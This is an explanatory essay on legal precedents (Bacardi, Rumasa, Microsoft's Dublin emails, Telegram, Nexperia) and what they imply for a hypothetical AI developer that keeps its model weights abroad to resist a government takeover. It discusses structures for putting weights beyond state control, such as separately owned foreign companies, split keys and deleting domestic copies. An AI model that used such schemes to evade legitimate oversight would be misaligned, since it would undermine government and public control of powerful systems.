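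Diplomacy can create an exception to the rule. New York's courts strongly resisted foreign confiscations, including those of the Soviet Union. But when the United States recognised the Soviet government in 1933, it accepted a transfer of the Soviet claims to the American assets of nationalised Russian companies. The Supreme Court then enforced those claims, most famously in *United States v. Pink* (1942), for the benefit of Americans who had lost property in Russia. Friendly reasoned that the agreement had made the Soviet decrees consistent with American policy from then on. A company that depends on a host country's courts therefore also depends on that country's diplomats. If Washington took over a frontier developer and wanted the copy in Ireland, it could offer the Irish government something in return.

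### Who kept the brand

American courts treat a trademark registered in the United States as property located there, even if a foreign company owns it. That rule saved the brand of another firm seized under Law 890, the brewery Nueva Fábrica de Hielo, which had registered Cerveza Cristal as an American trademark for a malt drink in 1957. All but one member of its executive committee fled to the United States, where they renewed the trademark and transferred it to a new company, Maltina. When Maltina sued a rival that was using the name, an expert on Cuban law testified that the confiscation had dissolved the brewery, because a corporation that loses all its capital ceases to exist. The trial court reluctantly concluded that the exiles had no right to transfer anything. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in *Maltina Corporation v. Cawy Bottling Company*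 (1972). Cuba could dissolve a company at home, but an American court did not have to let the dissolution determine who controlled a trademark in the United States.

Cuba had the same trouble with cigars. It took over the leading cigar makers and appointed its own managers, who kept shipping to American importers under the old names. A court found that these sales infringed the former owners' American trademarks, according to a case summary in vLex. Brauwelt, a trade magazine, writes that Cuba lost every court battle over the Bacardi name worldwide and had to switch to another brand, Havana Club. Brauwelt covers many years of litigation in one line, but Bacardi clearly kept its name.

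Havana Club had belonged to another family, the Arechabalas, whose business Cuba also seized in 1960. They let the American trademark lapse, and Cuba says it acquired the brand in 1976, according to the NZ Herald. Cuba's rum went on sale in more than 120 countries through the French company Pernod Ricard, according to an account from York University. In 1997 the Arechabalas sold their name and recipe to Bacardi, which lobbied for a law to stop nationalised Cuban companies from enforcing their trademarks in the United States. Cuba's rum remains banned there.

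The Bacardi and Arechabala families lost their rum businesses to the same government in the same year, but only the Bacardis kept their brand. Both families could use the same legal rule, but Bacardi also had distilleries, income and managers abroad, and could afford to renew its trademark registrations and sue imitators. An AI developer with a foreign data centre but no working business around it might end up more like the Arechabalas.

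### Spain takes the shares

Rumasa was the parent company of several hundred businesses, including banks and hotels, with about 65,000 employees. Six siblings owned all of Rumasa's shares, according to the European Court of Human Rights judgment in *Ruiz-Mateos v. Spain* (1993). The best known was José María Ruiz-Mateos.

Spain's financial authorities had worried for years that Rumasa's banks were lending too much to the group's other companies. On 23 February 1983 the government expropriated all the shares in the group's companies by decree, and on 29 June parliament replaced the decree with a law (BOE 1983). In the law's preamble, the government argued that suspending the banks' managers would not have been enough. The banks and companies owned one another, it said, so the group formed a single unit of management and risk, and the state had to take all of it.

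The law made the state the owner of the shares immediately and left the price to be set later. A government department took over all the powers of the companies' boards and shareholder meetings. It could appoint new managers, and company registrars had to enter their names and remove the old managers' names on the department's word alone. The new managers could then sign contracts, dismiss staff and start lawsuits in each company's name.

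One of the group's foreign companies was Williams & Humbert, an English firm that sold sherry under the trademark Dry Sack. Spain gained control of the firm without expropriating its shares, because Rumasa owned all of them and Spain now owned Rumasa.

The new managers soon found that Williams & Humbert no longer owned the Dry Sack trademark. They alleged that the family, while in charge, had improperly moved it to a Jersey company formed for the family's own benefit. They also alleged that $46 million had been improperly diverted from one of the group's banks. Williams & Humbert sued in London to get the trademark back, and Rumasa and two of its banks sued over the money.

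### Why the English courts let the company sue

The family and the other defendants denied any wrongdoing. They also wanted to add a fallback defence that, even if they had taken the trademark and the money, an English court should refuse to help because Spain was using the lawsuits to enforce its expropriation in England. English courts do not enforce another country's penal laws, and they can refuse to apply a foreign law that offends English public policy. *Ruiz Mateos v. the United Kingdom*, a later human rights case, records Ruiz Mateos's argument that the Spanish measures were arbitrary and discriminatory and gave the owners no proper compensation.

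After seven days of argument, the trial judge decided the answer was obvious and refused to allow the defence. The Court of Appeal agreed by two to one. All five judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached the same conclusion on 12 December 1985 in *Williams and Humbert Ltd v W. & H. Trade Marks (Jersey) Ltd* (1985). Lawyers often date the case to 1986, when the official law reports published it.

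States everywhere take property in the public interest and pay for it, and Lord Templeman cited constitutions that allow this, from revolutionary France to newly independent African states. English courts therefore recognise such takings by other governments, subject to limits that protect human rights. He said the defence might have worked if English or international law condemned all compulsory purchase by foreign governments.

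He then used two railways to illustrate the effect of a border. If Britain passed a law taking the line from London to Newhaven and the line from Dieppe to Paris, it would gain the English line but not the French one. If instead an English company owned the French line and Britain took all the company's shares, the company would still own the line, and Britain would control the company. No property in France would have changed hands, so a French court would have no territorial grounds to object.

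The same reasoning applied to the sherry:

1. Spain took the shares of Rumasa, a Spanish company, which it had the power to do.
2. Rumasa still owned all the shares of Williams & Humbert, as it had before.
3. Williams & Humbert still owned any claim it had against the people who took its trademark.
4. Williams & Humbert could therefore sue to enforce that claim, whoever owned Rumasa.

The case did not require an English court to enforce the Spanish law, because Spain had finished taking the shares, in Spain, before anyone went to court in London. Similarly, a bakery can sue a former manager to recover a van he took, and his objection to the bakery's new owner is no defence.

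The decision only prevented the defendants from using the nationalisation as a defence. It left the rest of the case for trial and did not establish that the family had done anything wrong.

### What each kind of taking would mean for Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield Inc., the American parent, owns all the shares of Larkfield Ireland, which holds a copy of the weights and runs its own data centre. If the US government takes only the parent's Oregon data centre, Larkfield Ireland can keep operating under the same executives, unless an American court orders the executives to shut it down.

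If the government takes all the shares of Larkfield Inc. instead, it does not need to confiscate anything in Ireland. It appoints new directors to the parent, and they use the parent's votes to replace the directors of Larkfield Ireland. The subsidiary's new directors change the bank mandates, ask for the passwords and dismiss anyone who refuses. If the old managers have already sent the weights to a friendly company in Zurich, Larkfield Ireland can sue them, as Williams & Humbert sued over Dry Sack. An Irish court could see this as an ordinary dispute between a company and its former managers.

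The same steps would work down a chain of subsidiaries in ten countries if the government had enough votes to appoint the parent's board. A small stake of the kind proposed for American AI companies would not be enough on its own.

### How far the distinction holds

The contrast between taking property and taking shares does not fully separate the two cases, because Cuba also claimed the Bacardi company itself. If the New York court had accepted that claim, Castro's government could have demanded the deposits at the Bank of Nova Scotia as their lawful owner. Taking a parent company gives a government control of its foreign property only if foreign courts accept the new management, and an American court would not do that for Cuba. In London, by contrast, Lord Templeman remarked that "No English judge could properly entertain such an attack launched on a friendly state." Spain was about to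 join the European Economic Community, to which Britain already belonged.

This is discouraging for a developer afraid of the US government. Its foreign sites would probably be in countries friendly to Washington, such as Ireland and Japan, because it can export advanced chips to them most easily. Their courts would be more likely to recognise an American takeover, as English courts did Spain's, than to reject it, as American courts did Cuba's. A hostile country might refuse to recognise the takeover, but few developers would want to keep their best model there.

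Compensation would also influence the courts, although a promise of payment may be worth very little. The Spanish law based the price of the shares on each company's balance sheet, adjusted to real values, with a panel in Madrid to settle disagreements. A year later the government had to issue public debt to cover the shortfall in the companies' finances, according to the Congreso de los Diputados' *Real Decreto-ley 8/1984, de 28 de junio* (1984). Under such a formula, shares in a company that owes more than it owns are worth nothing, and Ruiz-Mateos never received any compensation from the state. The dispute also reached the American courts, where one of the issues in *Williams and Humbert Ltd v W & H Trade Marks (Jersey) Ltd* (1988) was whether a law that provides for compensation is conclusive evidence that the state has paid it. A balance-sheet formula could be especially harsh on an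 AI company, because its investors are mostly paying for expected future profits.

Owners can also challenge expropriation in their home courts, where their chances may be no better. Pabada Vázquez (1983) argued that expropriation by statute was unconstitutional and left the owners defenceless. Spain's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the Rumasa decree in December 1983.

The host country can also take the local business for itself. Lord Templeman's railway company would keep its French line only until the French government decided to take it. In 2025 the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, without waiting for a court to decide who should run it. If Ireland took over Larkfield Ireland to keep it out of American control, Larkfield's founders might be no better off, because the Irish government would be in charge.

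The most promising protection is a foreign company that the parent does not own. If Larkfield's shareholders owned Larkfield Ireland directly, the US government could take every share of Larkfield Inc. without gaining any votes in the Irish company. Large companies have used similar structures. For ninety years Unilever had two parent companies, one Dutch and one British, each with its own shareholders. But the two had the same directors so that they could act as one business, and a government with power over those directors could have put pressure on both companies.

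Separate ownership also has to be genuine. The Jersey company did not belong to Rumasa, but it was still sued, because the new managers claimed that the trademark should never have left Williams & Humbert. When a state takes a company's shares, it also gains control of the company's legal claims against its former managers. If Larkfield Inc. gave its weights to an Irish sister company for nothing, a month before an expected takeover, the government's appointees could sue to recover them. They would have a much weaker case if the sister company had paid a fair price years earlier. But the sister company would then be the rightful owner, and Larkfield Inc. would need its permission to use the model.

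### Why weights are closer to yeast than to a trademark

The yeast is the closest equivalent to a model's weights among the things Bacardi sent abroad. A small sample is enough to grow as much as anyone needs, and taking one leaves the original in place. Bacardi also denied Cuba the yeast by destroying what remained there, as Larkfield might do by deleting the copy in Oregon. Larkfield would probably find this harder, because its model may also exist in backups, on a cloud company's servers and in government laboratories that already use it. Executives who ordered the deletion would also still be in California, where a court could punish them. Daniel Bacardi took a similar risk, since he knew he would be stuck in Cuba for several more weeks.

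A trademark is a right to stop other people from using a name. When courts abroad decided that the Bacardi name belonged to the exiles, Cuba could no longer sell rum under that name in those countries, even though it had the distillery. Model weights are different because a government with a copy of Larkfield's model and enough chips can run it whatever a foreign judge decides about ownership. A court in Dublin could order the Irish branch to stop using the weights, or forbid local customers to buy access to a disputed copy, but it could not stop the copy in Oregon from working. The trademark cases are therefore a reasonable guide to who may sell a model openly abroad, but a poor one to who can use it.

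Brands also stay valuable much longer than models. Maltina won its appeal almost twelve years after Cuba seized the brewery, and the name was still worth fighting over. The Rumasa companies waited almost three years from the expropriation to the House of Lords decision, which settled only whether the defendants could use one particular defence. If Larkfield's rivals release a new model every four months, a copy of its weights that spent almost three years in dispute would be eight generations behind.

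## Microsoft and Telegram: orders for data held abroad

Spain had to take Rumasa's shares before it could control the group's English subsidiary. A court can often obtain things held abroad more easily, by ordering a company under its jurisdiction to retrieve them. Microsoft spent more than four years resisting an American warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. Telegram says it has arranged its data centres so that no single country's courts can make it hand over its users' messages. Both companies relied on national borders to resist court orders, much as a frontier developer would rely on them to resist nationalisation.

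### The emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a judge in New York approved a warrant for everything Microsoft held on one email account, which federal agents linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States. The emails were all stored in its Dublin data centre, according to Justia's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018). Microsoft asked the court to cancel the part of the warrant that covered them. The court refused, and later held the company in contempt for not handing over the emails.

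Microsoft's staff in the United States could copy the emails without travelling to Dublin. The government therefore argued that the warrant worked like a subpoena, which orders the recipient to hand over documents it controls. Microsoft answered that a warrant authorises a search, and that this search would take place in Ireland.

In July 2016 the Second Circuit agreed with Microsoft that the warrant did not reach emails stored in Dublin. Courts presume that American statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the judges found no such indication in the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant. They decided that the law's warrant rules were mainly meant to protect users' privacy. Any invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would get hold of the emails, so they concluded that the warrant was an attempt to apply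 the law abroad.

This reasoning would help a developer with foreign data centres, but it made the outcome depend on where Microsoft chose to keep its files. Microsoft normally picked a data centre near the country a user gave when signing up, without checking the answer. Judge Lynch, who agreed with the result, was uneasy about this and urged Congress to update the law. The ruling also did not bind judges in most of the United States, and several of them soon ordered Google to produce emails wherever it stored them.

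### Control instead of location

The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but Congress acted before the justices could settle the disagreement. On 23 March, President Trump signed a spending bill that included the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (*CLOUD Act*, 2018). Section 2713 of the act requires a provider to preserve or disclose a customer's communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States.

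The government then obtained a new warrant to replace the old one (Howe, 2018, *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot*), so the parties had nothing left to dispute. In *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court cancelled the 2016 judgment, about twenty months after Microsoft had won it, and sent the case back so that the lower courts could erase the contempt finding and dismiss the case. The justices never decided whether Microsoft had been right about the old law.

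Possession and custody are usually obvious, but control is not. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2019) point out in *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* that the Act does not define the phrase. American judges have long used it in ordinary lawsuits, with two main tests for control. Some ask whether a company has the legal right to obtain the documents, and others ask whether it could get them in practice. Larkfield Inc. would probably have control of its Irish subsidiary's files under either test because it owns the subsidiary. If Larkfield's shareholders owned the Irish company separately, Larkfield Inc. might have no legal right to the files, but a judge using the practical test could still find control if the two companies shared executives and passwords.

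Courts enforced orders like this long before cloud computing. The Bank of Nova Scotia, where Bacardi had deposited its money, had an office in Miami. In the early 1980s a grand jury in Florida used that office to demand records from the bank's Caribbean branches, although local secrecy laws restricted their disclosure. The bank delayed, and in 1984 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $25,000 a day, totalling $1.825 million.

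### When foreign law forbids disclosure

Under the CLOUD Act, a provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow an order if it reasonably believes both that the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The judge then weighs the interests of both governments, the penalties the provider might face abroad and the importance of the information to the investigation. The law firm Shearman & Sterling saw this as Congress acknowledging some of the objections to warrants that reach overseas.

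The exception applies only if the other country's government has signed a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. Ireland had none in 2018, so Microsoft could not have used this procedure for the Dublin emails. It could still have asked the judge to respect Irish law out of comity, the courtesy that courts show to other countries' laws, but a judge can decide that American interests matter more. European data protection law does not accept a foreign court order as sufficient reason to send personal data abroad, so a provider that obeys an American order can be fined in Europe, and one that refuses can be fined in the United States.

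### What the CLOUD Act leaves out

The Act is a limited precedent for taking over a developer. It requires companies that carry or store other people's data to disclose that data when the government has a warrant or similar legal authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that to get a warrant for the contents of messages, investigators need probable cause to believe the messages contain evidence of a crime. Nothing in the Act lets the government confiscate a company, run its servers or take its model weights. If Larkfield keeps its weights on its own machines, they are not a customer's records.

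If Larkfield rents the machines, however, it is the cloud company's customer. Prosecutors investigating an illegal export, for example, might try to obtain a copy of the weights from an American cloud company as evidence. The cloud company could not use the objection described above, because its customer would be American. Obtaining the weights this way would be an unusual use of the law and would not give the government the right to run the model for its own purposes.

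The principle behind the Act matters more to a developer than its wording. If a court can make Microsoft's American staff fetch emails from Dublin, Congress could pass another law requiring Larkfield's staff in California to fetch model weights from Dublin or shut down the site there.

### What American companies promise European customers

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. He said that he could not, but that it had never happened. Amazon similarly says that since it began counting in 2020, it has not disclosed to the American government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States.

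These statements describe the past, and a change of policy in Washington could quickly make them out of date. Lawyers at the University of Cologne advised the German interior ministry that American law could reach data in Europe through a parent company's control of its subsidiaries. Their opinion became public in December 2025.

American cloud companies have responded with "sovereign cloud" services, which promise customers more local control. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. It set up German companies to run the service, staffs it with people who live in the European Union, and says the service could keep operating if it lost its connection to the rest of the world. That would help if a cable failed or managers in Seattle lost access. But Amazon still owns the German companies, so an American judge might well decide that Amazon controls their data.

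Microsoft lets customers hold their own encryption keys, so a court could force it to hand over those customers' stored files but not to decrypt them. As with Larkfield's split key, the protection is weaker while the files are in use.

It makes a bigger difference if the American company gives up ownership. Bleu, which belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini, sells Microsoft's services from data centres in France, and S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, does the same with Google's. France's strictest security certificate for cloud services, SecNumCloud, limits shareholders from outside the European Union to 24% of the company each and 39% together. S3NS obtained the certificate in December 2025. An American court would find it much harder to argue that Google controls S3NS than that Amazon controls its own subsidiary. But S3NS depends on Google for new versions of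 the software, so it has the same weakness as Larkfield's copy in Japan.

In April 2025 Microsoft also said that it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if necessary. It promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European services. Few large American companies have publicly come this close to the plan Larkfield has in mind, but the Swiss copy is meant to let European customers carry on without Microsoft, and it would not help Microsoft's executives keep control.

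### Telegram's several court orders

Telegram claims to have solved the problem of control without splitting up its business. It says in its FAQ that it stores ordinary chats in data centres around the world, controlled by different legal entities, and that it splits the decryption keys into parts that are never kept in the same place as the data they unlock. A government would therefore need court orders from several jurisdictions, which Telegram says a government could get only for something serious enough to convince very different legal systems. Telegram also says it has disclosed "0 bytes of user messages" to third parties.

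Outsiders cannot check this because Telegram does not publish its server software. The way the app works also gives some reason to doubt it. When a user logs in on a new phone, old chats appear almost at once, so Telegram's systems must be able to decrypt messages on demand, without a judge's approval in each country. Anyone who can change those systems could presumably make them decrypt messages for the police too. As with Larkfield's key holders, much depends on whether the people running each entity are free to refuse.

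A statement Telegram made in 2025 suggests that its data centres might not be so independent of each other. After reports that a contractor that worked on its network had ties to Russian security agencies, Telegram told IStories (2025), a Russian investigative outlet, that it owns all its servers and that its own employees maintain them. The contractor, GNM, denied having access to Telegram's data, keys or messages, according to Meduza's *Chats and punishment* (2025). Telegram wanted to reassure users that outsiders could not get in, but if one company owns and staffs every data centre, a government with power over its managers may not need several court orders to get the data.

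### The arrest at Le Bourget

French police arrested Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder and chief executive, at Le Bourget airport near Paris on 24 August 2024 and held him for four days. Judges then placed him under formal investigation and barred him from leaving the country. Infobae's *España investiga a Telegram por presuntas infracciones al reglamento europeo* (2026) lists the accusations, which include refusing to give information to authorised officials, complicity in distributing hacking software and child sexual abuse images, and laundering the proceeds of crime. DW's *France should have complained to Telegram, Durov says* (2024) quotes Durov's reply that charging a chief executive with crimes other people committed on his platform was "a misguided approach".

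Before Durov's arrest, Telegram's privacy policy allowed it to disclose a user's phone number and IP address only if a court order confirmed that the user was a terror suspect. Telegram introduced that rule in 2018, when Durov said the company had not yet shared any terrorist's data, according to RFE/RL's *Telegram CEO Defends New Privacy Policy, Says User Data Still Safe*. On 23 September 2024, a month after his arrest, Telegram extended the rule to suspects in any criminal case that involved breaking its terms of service. *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism* (Schneider, 2024) compared the two versions and found that Telegram had also removed a statement that it had received no secret government requests. The wider rule was still in the policy in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Telegram privacy policy* (2026).

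Telegram had also changed the wording of its FAQ. Pixel Envy's *Pavel Durov Is an Unreliable Narrator* found that earlier in 2024 Telegram claimed to have disclosed "0 bytes of user data". By October the claim covered only "user messages", which leaves out phone numbers and IP addresses.

### Did the arrest change the policy?

Telegram denies that it did. In a post on 2 October 2024, Durov wrote that "little has changed". He said that Telegram had been able to disclose such data since 2018, and that European requests had risen because more authorities had started sending them to the correct address. The company's own numbers partly support him, since it was already answering thousands of requests from India, but its disclosures to France rose after the arrest. The French figures below come from The New Arab's *Surge in Telegram user data passed to French authorities*, and the Indian ones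 from Durov's post and, for the last quarter, Gizmodo's *After Founder’s Arrest, Telegram Began Sharing Info on Thousands More Users*.

| Requests answered in 2024 | France | India |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4 | 2,461 |
| April to June | 6 | 2,151 |
| July to September | 210 | 2,380 |
| October to December | 673 | 7,649 |

A European address cannot explain why the Indian figure more than tripled at the end of the year. It also cannot explain the pattern in Britain, which is outside the European Union. Gizmodo found that more than 98% of the requests Telegram answered there in 2024 came in the last quarter. In early September, before Telegram changed its policy, French police sources told the newspaper Libération that the company had begun responding quickly to requests, according to ForkLog's *Telegram Enhances Response to EU Authorities’ Requests* (2024).

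Meduza's *Pavel Durov’s criminal case in France won’t go to trial* (2025) reports that a spokesperson for the French prosecutor told WIRED they decided to act against Durov after seeing how Telegram's failure to comply with police requests affected their work. The timing and the stated motive make it likely that the arrest caused much of the rise. The numbers do not prove this, because they count the requests Telegram answered, not the ones it received. Police in many countries may have asked more often once they heard that Telegram was replying.

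We can learn very little about the split keys from the rise, because Telegram gave the police phone numbers and IP addresses, while the keys are supposed to protect the contents of chats. There is no public evidence that Telegram has handed over private messages, so the keys may have worked exactly as it says.

The data Telegram handed over was still valuable to investigators. In November 2026 seven men stood trial in Paris over a public Telegram channel that called for violence against women. Lautier, in *Sept masculinistes jugés à Paris, Telegram a livré leurs données*, reports that Telegram closed the channel and supplied data that helped identify 58 of its members. He doubts the trial would have happened otherwise.

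### The case in 2026

In November 2025 the French authorities lifted Durov's travel ban and his duty to report regularly to police in Nice, according to heise's *Telegram founder*. But in May 2026 the Paris prosecutor said that the investigation was continuing and that Durov remained under judicial supervision, according to Point.md's *Pavel Durov a fost din nou audiat la Paris*. The two reports are hard to reconcile.

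On 8 July 2026 the investigating judges questioned Durov for a fourth time, for more than six hours. Blick's *Le patron de Telegram interrogé durant six heures à Paris* quotes his lawyers, who said that after almost two years there was still no evidence for the accusations and that they had filed appeals in France and in European courts. French officials said that Telegram had cooperated better since the arrest. Telegram insisted that the only difference was that France now addressed its requests properly.

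Other governments have put pressure on Telegram's founder. Russia ordered his arrest in July 2026 and accused him of helping terrorism, according to La Nación's *Nuevo golpe contra Telegram* (2026). In November he said a Spanish regulator was investigating Telegram over a message it had sent to users in Spain. Infobae notes that he did not name the regulator or show any documents. Telegram's developers have moved several times to avoid unfriendly rules, and the company says they are ready to leave Dubai if the rules there change. These moves have not protected its founder from pressure by governments in countries where he travels or where the app has users.

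### An order and an arrest

The American government wanted the contents of one account and knew that Microsoft held them. Microsoft could spend years arguing about the meaning of a statute, risking nothing worse than a contempt finding in the meantime. France wanted Telegram, which is based in Dubai, to answer its requests in general. It didn't need to find Telegram's servers or work out which entity held which key, because it could arrest the company's chief executive when he landed at an airport near Paris.

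Arresting an executive is a much less precise way to get data than issuing a warrant, but it can achieve more. The CLOUD Act entitles American investigators to particular records, while Telegram changed its policy for users everywhere after the arrest. An arrest also works against a company with no office or servers in the country. France still sends ordinary requests abroad. In April 2026 the Ministère de la Justice (2026) told officials in charge of criminal investigations to ask messaging services for evidence directly, including those established outside France.

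An AI developer is now in a similar position. In May 2026 the Paris public prosecutor asked investigating judges to charge xAI, the social network X, Elon Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino (Parquet de Paris, 2026). The suspected offences include denial of crimes against humanity through xAI's chatbot, Grok. If those summoned do not appear, the prosecutor wants the judges to issue warrants that would have the same effect as charging them in person. Musk can reduce the risk of arrest by staying out of France, but Larkfield's executives could not so easily stay out of the United States because they live in California.

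### A design that could resist both

Messages are best protected when the company has nothing useful to hand over. Telegram offers this in its Secret Chats, which use end-to-end encryption, so only the people talking hold the keys. But a secret chat stays on the devices where it began, whereas users can read ordinary chats on any phone or computer, which Telegram advertises as a main advantage over WhatsApp. Secret Chats would not have kept Durov out of trouble, since the accusations against him also concern moderation and information about users. An AI developer cannot use this design for weights that it needs to run.

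Larkfield would instead need the separately owned foreign company that the Rumasa case pointed to, with chips from a supplier that the American government could not command. Larkfield's chief executive could then truthfully tell a judge that she could not retrieve the weights.

The judge might not believe her. In the 1990s an American couple, Michael and Denyse Anderson, put money from a telemarketing scheme into a trust in the Cook Islands, in the Pacific. Under its terms, they would stop being trustees if a court tried to make them bring the money back. When an American judge ordered them to do so, the foreign trustee removed them and refused to send the money, which stayed in the Cook Islands. The judge jailed the couple for contempt. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding in *FTC v. Affordable Media*. It doubted that they had lost control, because they had kept another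 role that gave them power over the trust.

Larkfield would run the same risk if it wrote a clause that cut California off on the day of a takeover but left its executives a way to regain access. An early and genuine separation would be more convincing, but Larkfield would lose most of the benefits of having a foreign branch. The executives could not dismiss the branch's managers, collect its profits or stop it from selling the model to a customer they distrusted. If the model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, they could only ask the foreign company to switch it off.

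The foreign managers could also risk arrest if American prosecutors accused them of stealing the weights, and they might have to avoid international travel. Ireland, Japan and Switzerland all have extradition treaties with the United States, although these generally apply only to conduct that is a crime in both countries.

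## Nexperia, 2025–2026: a company split between two governments

A foreign branch is more likely to survive a takeover if its host government supports it. China supported the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, after the Dutch government intervened in the company in September 2025. Some manufacturers that used Nexperia's chips had to stop production, and the Dutch minister suspended his order after seven weeks. The chief executive did not get his job back, however. By November 2026 Nexperia was operating as two rival businesses, one backed by a Dutch court and the other by a Chinese court.

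### A chip made on two continents

Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and began as part of the electronics company Philips. Wingtech, a Shanghai-listed company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips in enormous numbers. In cars, they help control the headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026).

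In a letter to parliament dated 19 November 2025, Vincent Karremans, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, described how Nexperia makes its chips (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). Factories in Europe, mainly in Germany and Britain, produce most of the silicon wafers, thin discs that each carry thousands of chips. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut up the wafers, then package and test the chips.

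Before the dispute, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China. The head of the Chinese unit gave this figure to Yicai for *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), and he had an interest in stressing his plant's importance. Karremans wrote that most of the wafers came from Europe, but gave no percentage.

Suppose customers wanted 100 chips. Without Dongguan, the head office would have silicon for most of them but could finish only about 30. Dongguan could finish 70 but would soon run out of silicon.

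### The minister's order

The United States put pressure on Nexperia before the Netherlands did. In December 2024 it added Wingtech to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. In June 2025 Dutch officials learned that Washington would soon extend the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, which would include Nexperia. Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026), a law firm's account of the dispute, cites a record of a conversation that month between Dutch and American officials. The record indicated that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to qualify for an exemption.

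Washington published the new rule on 30 September 2025. On the same day, Karremans used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that lets ministers give orders to keep essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had used it before, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). In the *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* of 14 October 2025, Karremans told parliament that he had acted without instructions from any other country. That may be true. The Dutch government also told a court that it had been preparing the order before the American rule came in, but the rule gave it a strong reason to want Zhang gone.

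Karremans gave a different reason. He said that Zhang had been improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang controlled and did not belong to Nexperia. He also said there were plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had moved. Zhang denies the allegations.

The order covered Nexperia and 30 subsidiaries, branches and offices around the world, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*. For up to a year, none of them could change its assets, intellectual property, business or staff without the minister's permission. Ordinary production and exports could continue, and Karremans wrote that the order required them to.

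The state acquired no shares, factories or profits, and it appointed no one to run the company. Karremans insisted that the order was not a takeover and that it made the state a supervisor who could block harmful decisions. This power resembles the veto that comes with a golden share, except that the government did not have to buy a share or negotiate for the veto.

### The court and the chief executive

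The Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies, went further than the minister. On 1 October, several of Nexperia's directors asked it to investigate the company. It granted the first emergency measures without a hearing, which it had never done before, as the lawyer Hennis pointed out in *Nexperia* (2025). On 7 October, after a hearing, it suspended Zhang as a director and arranged for a temporary director with a casting vote. It also transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator.

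Wingtech's Hong Kong subsidiary, Yuching, still owns the shares. Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the court's summary of a later ruling, explains that the transfer is temporary and only deprives Yuching of its voting majority. Yuching kept one share so it could attend shareholder meetings and receive information. Spain had to take ownership of Rumasa's shares before it could choose the managers, whereas the Dutch court removed Yuching's voting majority without changing who owned the company.

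Karremans said the court case was legally separate from his order, and the court agrees that it played no role in its decision. But the two were closely connected in practice. The *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* of 3 December 2025 confirms that the state joined the case and supported the directors' requests, because the measures they wanted would further reduce the danger that had worried the minister.

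### Two blockades

China responded on 4 October, more than a week before the Dutch order became public, by requiring a licence for deliveries to customers from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The process for getting one was unclear and slow. The plants in Malaysia and the Philippines operated as usual, but they could not replace the supply from Dongguan.

In mid-October the Chinese unit told its employees to follow local managers rather than the head office. Under Dutch law the head office still controlled the Chinese subsidiaries through their shares, and by the reasoning in the Rumasa case it should have been able to replace their managers. But in China a document stamped with a company's official seal can bind the company, so whoever holds the seal can sign contracts and deal with banks. Nexperia later complained of misappropriated seals and unauthorised bank accounts. To get the seals back,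 the head office would have needed help from Chinese officials, who had little reason to give it.

At the end of October, the head office used its one strong source of leverage and stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the local managers had refused to pay for them. The Chinese unit also lost access to the company's computer systems. The unit's chief executive, John Chang, later recalled that it had orders and customers but no material to work on, according to *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), an article on a Chinese state website.

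Carmakers soon ran short of parts that cost very little. A car with no chip for its airbag cannot leave the factory, and a manufacturer has to test a replacement chip before using it. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. Karremans acknowledged in his November letter that some companies had come to a standstill, and wrote that he and his officials were talking to other governments almost every day.

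### Seven weeks later

On 1 November, the United States and China announced a deal to resume exports of Nexperia chips from China. The United States then suspended its new ownership rule for a year from 10 November. Chinese officials began granting exemptions to companies that applied for them.

On 19 November Karremans suspended his order but did not revoke it. *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) describes the suspension as a "constructive step". Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfer of production equipment or knowledge between its sites. The court's measures also remained in force, and Karremans wrote that they made him more confident about suspending the order. Some people took the suspension as a Dutch surrender, and Dow Jones corrected *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby,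 2025) because the original article implied that Wingtech had regained full control.

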